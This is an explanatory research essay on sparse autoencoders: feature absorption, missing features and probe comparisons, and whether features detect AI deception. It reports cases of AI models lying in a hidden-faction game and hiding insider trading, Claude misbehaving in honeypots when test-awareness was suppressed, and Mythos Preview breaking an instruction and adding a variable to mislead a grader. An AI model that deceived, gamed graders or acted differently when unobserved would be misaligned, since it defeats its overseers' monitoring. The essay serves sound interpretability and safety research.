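With $\delta$ = 0, both features do what their names suggest. On a token about another kind of deception, the deception feature has a strength of 1 and the scam feature is off, whatever $\delta$ is. On a scam token, the deception feature has a strength of $1 - \delta$ and the scam feature a strength of 1, so the decoder returns

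$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The copy is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the penalty can favour one value over another. If scams make up a share $p_{\text{scam}}$ of all tokens and other deceptions a share $p_{\text{other}}$, the strengths add up, on average, to

$$p_{\text{scam}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

This is smallest at $\delta$ = 1, where the deception feature is completely silent on scams.

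The penalty in the proof adds up only the features' strengths, while the penalty for the Claude dictionaries first multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction. The scam feature's direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, so the penalty on a scam token becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 40% less than in the proof.

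Dictionaries with a top-k rule have no penalty on activation strength, but training them creates a similar incentive. If the scam feature also represents what the other feature would, one of the *k* places on that token becomes free for a different feature, which helps only when places are scarce.

### A deception feature with holes in it

In an invented example, 1,000 out of 10 million tokens are about someone deceiving someone. A small dictionary has one general feature that catches them all. A larger dictionary has the same general feature plus four narrower ones, and absorption is complete:

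| Kind of deception | Tokens | General feature, small dictionary | General feature, larger dictionary | Narrower feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Lies to a partner or relative | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Spies and false identities | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Politicians' false promises | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

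The general feature's firing rate drops from 1 in 10,000 tokens to 1 in 200,000, although deception is as common as before. Anyone who looked only at this feature would conclude that the model rarely represents deception.

The label "deceiving someone" would still get a perfect grade, because all 50 tokens where the feature is active are about deception. A small random sample of tokens where the feature is inactive would probably contain none of the errors either, because only 1 token in 10,000 is about deception.

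In this example, the general feature stops activating on common kinds of deception but still activates on unusual ones. This could help with safety, because if the dictionary has no feature for an AI that deceives its developers, the general feature should still activate on it. But a bigger dictionary might have such a feature, and the general one would then stop activating on this kind of deception. An engineer monitoring the general feature would need to know about the new one to detect it.

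### Words that start with S

In an artificial setting with four concepts and four features, Chanin and colleagues could produce or prevent absorption by changing how the concepts occurred together. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the more common concept's feature stopped activating wherever both were present.

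The effect was weaker when the concepts were less closely connected. When the common concept varied in strength, its feature usually still activated alongside the narrower one, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and it didn't activate when the concept was somewhat weaker than usual. When the narrower concept occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common concept's feature kept about two-thirds of its strength. So a feature for AI in general probably wouldn't absorb much of a deception feature, because most text about AI has nothing to do with deception.

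To test real models, the researchers used the first letters of words, which have a known right answer. One Gemma Scope feature seemed to track words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

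Switching off the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, switching it off had little effect. This is good evidence that the "short" feature had taken over the spelling information and wasn't just active at the same time.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

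First letters are an extreme case, however, because every word has one and "short" always starts with S. Deception has no such strict rule, and it isn't known whether a model's activity on a text about a scam contains a general deception direction. If it doesn't, there is nothing to absorb, and the model has several separate concepts. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where gaps would matter, but their experiments cover only spelling.

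### Do the general features come back?

Larger dictionaries can keep the general features found in smaller ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary.

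In three hierarchies (prefixes, places and species), one of the two largest dictionaries recovered the most concepts at every level. In some cases a general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then reappeared at a larger size.

The researchers give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent one word for the pair. But that word wouldn't work for a tree somewhere else, so with a larger vocabulary, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary learns the most common basic concepts first and keeps them as it grows.

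The theory requires the number of active features per input to suit the number of concepts present. Chanin and colleagues found the most absorption where few features could be active, which is consistent with this. The two sets of results are harder to reconcile on dictionary size, since absorption got worse between the 16,000-feature and 65,000-feature versions of Gemma Scope. Perhaps those dictionaries were still at the stage where general features disappear. It may also matter that an embedding model summarises a whole text, while the Gemma dictionaries work token by token.

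### Nested dictionaries

Researchers have also changed the training to discourage absorption. In a nested dictionary, often called a Matryoshka dictionary, they train the first few thousand features to rebuild the activity as well as possible on their own. They train each larger set, which includes the smaller ones, to do the same, up to the full dictionary.

The scam example shows why this should help. Suppose the deception feature belongs to the inner set and the scam feature doesn't. On a scam token, the inner set can produce only $(1-\delta)u$, which leaves an error with a squared length of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now adds $\delta^2$ to the loss on each scam token, while it saves $\lambda\delta$ in penalty if the penalty counts strengths only, and counts them once. The best choice is therefore

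$$\delta = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

instead of 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the deception feature would keep 95% of its strength on scams.

Nesting works only if a boundary between two sets separates the general feature from the narrower one. In the invented example, deception occurs on 1 in 10,000 tokens and scams on 1 in 25,000. If features go to concepts in order of frequency, as the results for Claude suggest, a boundary at about 15,000 features would protect the deception feature from the scam feature. A boundary at 2,000 would leave both outside the inner set, and one at 50,000 would put both inside, so absorption could continue in either case. Nesting should therefore best protect very general and very common concepts, which usually aren't the ones that matter for safety.

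### A different dictionary every time

Chance also affects which concepts get a feature. In their largest test of this, Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both closely matched those of a single feature in another dictionary.

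Two of these dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Across all nine, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features seem to turn up in nearly every run, and many in only one or a few.

Features that only one run finds can still be meaningful. One of them was for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Rarity doesn't explain all of the disagreement between runs. The most frequently active features appeared in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many of the features found only once were active more often than the shared ones.

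The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Whether a dictionary with millions of features includes a particular narrow one, such as the one for treacherous turns, may therefore depend partly on chance. If a public dictionary has no feature for feigned loyalty, another trained from a different starting point may well have one. Training several dictionaries for a small open model and searching them all would take fairly little compute.

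### Curves and outliers

Michaud and colleagues studied continuous families of concepts, like the points around a circle. Such a family could use up many of an autoencoder's features and also make each one rarer. If the family is present on 1 in 1,000 tokens and 24 features each cover one arc of it, each feature is active on about 1 in 24,000 tokens.

A dictionary with this problem should contain many features that point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues measured how close each feature was to its nearest neighbour and found differences between dictionaries for language models and for vision models, but their results didn't settle whether real dictionaries waste many features this way. It is also unclear whether deception forms such a family, ranging for instance from white lies to fraud.

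Features can also be dead before training starts. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) compared identical autoencoders on different models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but over 70% were on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

The cause was that some of the numbers in AlphaFold3's activity are always large and hardly change from one input to the next. If a feature's random starting weights happen to point away from this constant part, its score is always far below zero. It never activates, so training never improves it. The researchers measure the problem as

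$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the list of average values and $\sigma$ the list of how much each value varies. In a test on 100,000 samples, the expected share of features with scores that never exceed zero is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the area under the normal curve up to that point. At AlphaFold3's $\gamma$ of about 15, this comes to 39%. With a top-k rule that allows 64 of 8,192 features, the corresponding formula gives 98%, because the few features that point towards the constant part win every time.

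Subtracting the average activation before training solves most of this problem. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Outliers weren't a serious obstacle for the language models in this study, since the researchers could train dictionaries with no dead features for every model they tried. Those dictionaries were much smaller than the largest one for Claude, so the many dead features in that one may have another cause.

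Outliers can also distort the rankings that researchers use to choose features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models where a few extremely large activation values concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with several whose other components cancel out. Switching off one of those several features breaks the cancellation and makes the model's output much worse, so the feature looks very important.

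Each training run uses a different set of features for this. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

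This problem involves only about 1% of the live features. It also doesn't explain most of the disagreement between runs, because only 44–68% of features matched even after the correction. The ranking problem didn't appear in dictionaries with a ReLU and a penalty on strength, the type Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, so it gives little reason to doubt the published Claude features.

The effect on quality scores is more worrying. The dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the traces of a concept like deception lie outside that direction, as seems likely, a dictionary can miss many of them and still score almost perfectly.

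### Comparing a dictionary with a probe

Researchers can train a linear probe for a concept to tell whether it is rare in the model or just badly covered by the dictionary. This is most informative when researchers compare three classifiers: a probe on the model's raw activity, a probe on all the feature strengths together, and the best single feature.

| Probe on raw activity | Probe on all features | Best single feature | Likely explanation |
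|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The concept has its own feature |
| Good | Good | Poor | Several features share the concept, perhaps through splitting or absorption |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The reconstruction error contains much of the information |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model may not represent the concept, or not along one direction |

The second and third rows would mean the method is at fault. Chanin and colleagues ran part of this comparison for features that detect a word's first letter. In every Gemma Scope dictionary they tested, the best single features did worse than a probe on the raw activity. In dictionaries with few active features per token, these features were usually right when active but missed many cases. They caught more cases, but were wrong more often, in dictionaries with many active features per token.

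In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data. Probes based on dictionaries did worse than ordinary linear probes, which the researchers found worked very well and took little compute. Harmful requests are a familiar subject for a chat model, so the failure suggests that a dictionary can lack good features even for something the model represents clearly.

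The chosen task may also have been an unlucky one, but two larger comparisons looked at many concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activity and others on the features of a dictionary for that model. They also made the tasks harder by providing few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, or wrong labels. A dictionary that isolates the relevant concepts should help most in these conditions, but the feature-based probes didn't beat the ordinary ones in any of them.

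Dictionaries at first looked useful for some other tasks, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset or spotting poor-quality data. Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple methods that don't use a dictionary. A summary of this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results substantially more negative than those in an earlier post. It also says that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to how well a dictionary does on the tasks people care about.

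The other large comparison, by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that four simple methods detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did. One was a linear probe, and another was asking a language model whether the concept was present.

The feature-based probes for lying in *Beyond Liars' Bench* came closer to ordinary probes. That would put lying in one of the first two rows of the table but doesn't show which, so relying on a single feature labelled "lying" would still be risky.

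### What the dictionary leaves out

Where feature-based probes do worse, some of the missing information must be in the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error for public dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 tokens.

The error can be partly predicted from the activity, so it is not just noise. Multiplying the activity by a single fixed matrix typically predicted about half of the error, with a range from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large sets of directions. A linear probe can still read such directions, as with the faint lying in the toy example near the beginning.

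One analysis divides a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error into three parts. The first consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would learn, so it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second would remain even in very large dictionaries if current trends continue. Both can be linearly predicted from the model's activity, but the third part cannot. In the middle layers, this third part stayed about the same size across dictionaries that differed greatly in size but had similar numbers of active features per token.

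The researchers trained new autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts separately. The one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately, and its features were harder to interpret, so this part probably contains fewer ordinary undiscovered concepts. But leaving it out still made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to its size.

Larger dictionaries also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. This suggests that scaling won't eventually remove all the error, at least with the same training method. These results don't show whether the error contains information about deception, because Engels and colleagues didn't look for particular concepts in it. Training a probe for lying on the error alone would be one way to check.

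### Is the probe test fair?

Sparse autoencoders have a built-in disadvantage in these comparisons. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the original activity, so a probe on the original should usually perform better if it has enough labelled examples. Researchers hoped that features would generalise better to new kinds of text because they isolate meaningful concepts.

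Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange that this hope isn't justified. Even if a dictionary split a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a classifier restricted to a few of its features to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He therefore sees the result as a limit of interpretability in general, and thinks there was never a strong reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting.

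A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been fine, but that a real gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. On this view, either the model doesn't use harmful intent as a concept or the dictionaries are bad.

The dictionary may contain a feature for the model's own concept of harmful intent, which overlaps heavily with the benchmark's definition but isn't identical to it. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher than the feature, even though the feature describes the model better. To check for this, the commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the benchmark's labels.

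### Finding what nobody asked about

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that dictionaries are best at finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. Their argument is also a reply to the negative results, because detecting a concept, steering towards it and removing it all require someone to have chosen the concept already. A researcher might instead ask which concepts in a headline predict that people will click on it, or which concepts a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. A probe can't answer these questions, because the researcher doesn't know which concept to train it to detect. The internal-conflict feature found when Claude claimed to have forgotten a word is one example of a concept nobody had specified in advance.

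The argument is a good reason to keep using dictionaries, but rare or missing features can still cause problems. A researcher can only discover concepts for which the dictionary has a usable feature. Because of absorption, the feature they find may be much narrower than the concept the model uses. A search could also find nothing suspicious because of the autoencoder's random starting weights.

Marks sees most of the value in cases where the concept is known but no data isolates it. Suppose a model gives correct answers to people who already believe them. Its answers might depend on what it represents as true or on what the person wants to hear. A probe trained on labelled examples of this kind can't distinguish honesty from sycophancy. Someone who understands the features could perhaps tell which ones the model relies on. Another participant doubted that this problem would arise often, since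 developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

### Giving up on a complete list

After the results on harmful intent and other work from the same period, the DeepMind team announced that it would deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders for the time being. The team member in the exchange with Marks said that the probe experiment was only one reason. Several other attempts at practical tasks had failed, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. The technical problems included absorption, missing features, and features that often fail to activate when they should.

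People's disappointment with sparse autoencoders depends largely on what they had hoped for. Some wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's features, which they could check one by one for anything dangerous. One participant in the discussion now puts sparse autoencoders in the same category as clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups without discovering the "true" ones. Paulo and Belrose reached a similar view because separate training runs produced different features.

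Marks agreed and said he had always treated dictionaries this way. He thinks people who were counting on a complete list have to change their minds. But he doubts that an exhaustive account would be worth much more than a rough one, and argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

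## Do these features activate when a model itself deceives or flatters?

Sometimes they do, but the features that activate are often not the ones labelled for deception or flattery. When a Gemma 2 model lied about which side it was on in a game, most of the features labelled for deception did not activate. In versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious, the clearest signal was a feature for the speech of unpleasant characters.

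### Reading about a lie and telling one

A feature could activate on every story about betrayal and still stay off when the model itself deceives someone. Novels usually make it clear that a character is lying, because the narrator says so or the reader already knows the truth. A feature learned from such text can respond to any of these clues, which may be missing when a model lies to a user. For example, "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether it is true or false, and only information elsewhere in the conversation makes it a lie.

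The opposite can happen too. A model that explains how romance scams work is being honest, although its answer is full of deception. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | The model deceives | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The feature activates | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The feature stays off | Missed case | Correct silence |

The miss rate is the share of deceptive responses on which the feature does not activate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest responses on which it does. A test has to measure both, because a feature that always or never activates gets a perfect score on one of them. The test also has to establish when the model is deceiving, which is difficult because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Experimenters therefore tend to use prompts that contain the truth.

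### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a company monitors a million responses a day, and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A feature activates on 90% of the deceptive responses and on 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and the 90% is generous.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

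Fewer than 1% of the alarms are right. If *p* is the share of responses that are deceptive, *s* the share of those that the feature catches, and *a* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$q = \frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1-p) \times a}$$

In a test set where half the responses are deceptive, 98.9% of the same feature's alarms would be correct. Good results on a balanced test set are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would work in ordinary use. For half the alarms to be correct in ordinary use, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

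Even 1% is hard to meet for a feature that activates on single tokens. If an honest response has 500 tokens and stray activations are independent, the feature can activate on at most about 1 honest token in 50,000. That is slightly below the upper bound on the mean activation rate in Claude's 34M dictionary.

Most of the flags would be false alarms, but the feature could still work as a quick first filter before a slower check. Reviewers who read only the flagged responses would find one deceptive response in every 112, instead of one in 10,000.

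### Lies in a game

*The Secret Agenda*, by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, uses a test that leaves little doubt about when a model is lying. The test adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The prompt makes the model the Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if elected president, and includes an invented transcript of the first five rounds. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side the model is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

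All 38 models lied at least once. The models had from two to 30 trials each, and Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials. When the researchers renamed the factions snails and slugs, all six models they tested still lied at least once.

The researchers then examined a Gemma 2 model using a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features, choosing features whose labels contained words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of these, with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", stayed inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

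The deception features often failed to activate when the model lied, although the study gives no exact miss rate. It is also unclear whether the secrecy feature responded to the lie. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature might activate just as much if the model told the truth. Comparing the model's lies with truthful answers to the same prompt would help, and the researchers list further control conditions as future work. An appendix describes two of the four silent features as "consistently flagged", but does not make clear whether this refers to their labels or their activations.

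The same features also did not activate on selected examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. Because Gemma was only reading another model's lies, this suggests that the features miss many cases of strategic deception even when the model isn't the one lying.

### Turning the deception features down

The steering tests on Llama 3.3 70B used the version of the game with snails and slugs. The researchers turned each of their hand-picked features down as far as the software allowed, and also turned features up. Turning down the features labelled for deception never made the model honest. It kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

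There were three exceptions. Fully suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the output barely coherent. Maximising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.

The last of these shows that a feature can be enough to cause lying without being necessary for it. If the feature was already off while the model lied, turning it down would change little. The failure of suppression and the inactivity of the labelled features may therefore reflect the same problem, though the researchers observed them in different models.

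The automated labels could be wrong, and the feature labelled "tactical deception" could really respond to something like military history or spy novels. If so, the experiment shows that one can't find deception features by searching for the word, and the dictionary may contain a good one under another name. The researchers accept this possibility, but also suggest that the model may instead spread deception over many components, with no single feature for it. Absorption by narrower features could produce the same result.

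They also tried an approach that doesn't rely on labels. They sorted a Llama 70B model's responses to 149 prompts about insider trading by whether it made the illegal trade or refused, then looked for features whose average activation differed between the two groups. The groups separated visibly in plots. But the most distinctive features in a labelled dictionary for the smaller 8B model were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. A response that places a trade would normally contain quantities and order codes, so these features may only reflect what a trade looks like. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some large differences will also arise by chance.

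The game's prompt includes instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore don't show that models lie spontaneously. A model following these instructions may represent the situation as role-play, in which case features for games or fiction would match more naturally than features for betrayal.

### Features for fake text in Claude Sonnet 4.5

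Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders in its pre-release safety checks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a version from partway through the model's final training. Researchers used it to compare an early version with the finished model and ranked features by how much their average activation had grown.

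Several of the tests were "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting audit files that incriminate it. On these, the features whose activation grew the most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model writing that it suspected a test.

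The scenarios were fake, so the features were detecting a real property of them. To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that might represent being tested. Ten came from the dictionary and four from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, and in over 80% of them it said it might be in a test. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehavior was between 0% and 5% for most directions, and the highest was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features with equal force produced no misbehavior in about 1,000 responses, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved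 in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

This is good evidence that features can reveal something about a model's conduct that isn't apparent from its answers. The effect doesn't require a scheming model, and Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. The features were much less useful for detecting misbehaviour in individual trials, as they explained only a small fraction of the variation in whether it occurred.

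Some labels were also baffling. In tests about financial crime, the feature that had grown the most had the human-written label "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Perhaps the feature responds more broadly to role-play or to requests that a model would normally refuse.

### Later Claude models and other tools

*White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradient attribution to find which features affected the output. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and used features related to deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and awareness of being tested. The low share of correct alarms matters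 less here, because developers can look for patterns across many flagged transcripts and don't have to act on any single one.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. This finding concerns the model's representations in general, so it isn't evidence that any particular feature works.

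Some of the most striking findings about recent Claude models come from a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser *V*, receives the activity *x* from a single token and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor *R*, tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training lowers

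$$L = \operatorname{average}\left[\; \lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2 \;\right]$$

There is no fixed list of features, so a description can combine ideas that have no dictionary entry. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers encouraged readability by first training both copies on text summaries written by Claude. The finished versions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

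In one training transcript, a user told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Descriptions of the model's activity presented the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, but the model's written output did not mention this purpose.

In another example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think it had planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with sparse autoencoder features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran and outweighed the one for numbers ending in 92. These arithmetic features helped explain the misleading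 answer, but a monitor for deception features would not have covered them.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested. They counted more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also counted two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. These false positives show that this method, which has no dictionary, can also flag text about testing when no test is taking place.

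The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is processing. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions that way. This makes the plausible story about the macro hard to verify.

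The table shows which tools produced the main findings on Claude:

| Model | Finding | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Features for fake and fictional text grew on safety tests | Sparse autoencoder |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressing signs of a test led to some misconduct | Sparse autoencoder features and directions from prompt pairs |
| Opus 4.6 | The model often recognised tests without saying so | Natural language autoencoder |
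| Opus 4.6 | Its own answer overrode the calculator's | Natural language autoencoder, checked with sparse autoencoder features |
| Mythos Preview | Training transcripts were monitored for deception and reward hacking | Sparse autoencoder |
| Mythos Preview | A variable served to mislead a grader | Natural language autoencoder |

### A toxic character in GPT-4o

The best results for sparse autoencoder features come from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced this by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly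 by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

To find the cause of the misconduct, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misconduct most strongly.

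The strongest feature was the "toxic persona", which in ordinary documents activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it suppressed such answers in the harmful versions. Its average activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. This test slightly favors the feature, because the researchers had ranked features using some of the same misaligned models, although they report that one such model is enough to find the most relevant features.

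The toxic-persona feature could also give an early warning of misconduct. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad health advice or code. Misconduct appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activation already rose substantially at 5%. Its activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which became more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misconduct test.

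These results are averages for a whole model. They show that a developer could compare two versions and notice that something has gone wrong, which is easier than deciding whether one particular answer is deceptive. If the feature were used to monitor single conversations, it could raise false alarms, because it also activates strongly on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character, and the model may well refuse those prompts.

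### Broad features and narrow ones

None of the ten features is labelled for deception, power-seeking or harm caused by AI. Several are for sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice, and others are for conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narration. Many respond to properties shared across long stretches of a document, and the individual tokens they activate on have no obvious connection to the subject.

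This counts against the idea that bad conduct depends on a rare, narrow feature found only in a huge dictionary. Sarcasm and nasty characters are common in web text, and a dictionary with a sixteenth as many features as the largest one trained on Claude was big enough to include features for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

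A later study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), supports part of this account. It reports finding the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, and compares their effects with those of matched random directions. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is also consistent with this account. On its honeypots, the features whose activation fell most notably during training included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs.

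A broad persona feature doesn't explain every kind of misconduct. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. The search also selected for malicious answers, so it was unlikely to find a feature for one subtle lie by an otherwise helpful assistant. The researchers already knew what the misconduct was and could reproduce it easily, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. They describe this as a relatively straightforward case.

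### Sycophancy

An answer can be sycophantic without flattery, such as when an assistant agrees in a dry, factual tone with a user's wrong belief about a medicine. A feature for effusive praise, like the one that made Claude 3 Sonnet call its user a genius under steering, would probably not activate on such an answer and might activate on a sincere compliment.

A direct test would compare answers that agree with a user's false claims to answers that correct the same claims, measuring the feature only on the assistant's words. If the feature also activated on the user's message, it might only be detecting that the user wanted approval. The Gemma study described earlier isn't such a test, because its probe combined many features.

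The audit of Sonnet 4.5 gives some indirect evidence. On a small set of handwritten prompts that test for sycophancy, features for explanatory language and factual, encyclopaedic content became more active during training as the model became less sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with users. If so, the useful sign of lower sycophancy was more activity in features for explanation. The comparison covers only average changes during training, and many other things changed too.

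Sycophancy toward reward models, the programs that score answers during training, is a harder test of these features. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to please these programs instead of its users. They first trained it on text about an invented academic paper that lists 52 preferences reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

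Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator different sets of tools and had it look for the cause of this behaviour. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help the investigator, whichever other tools it had. The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find the cause even without access to the model's training data.

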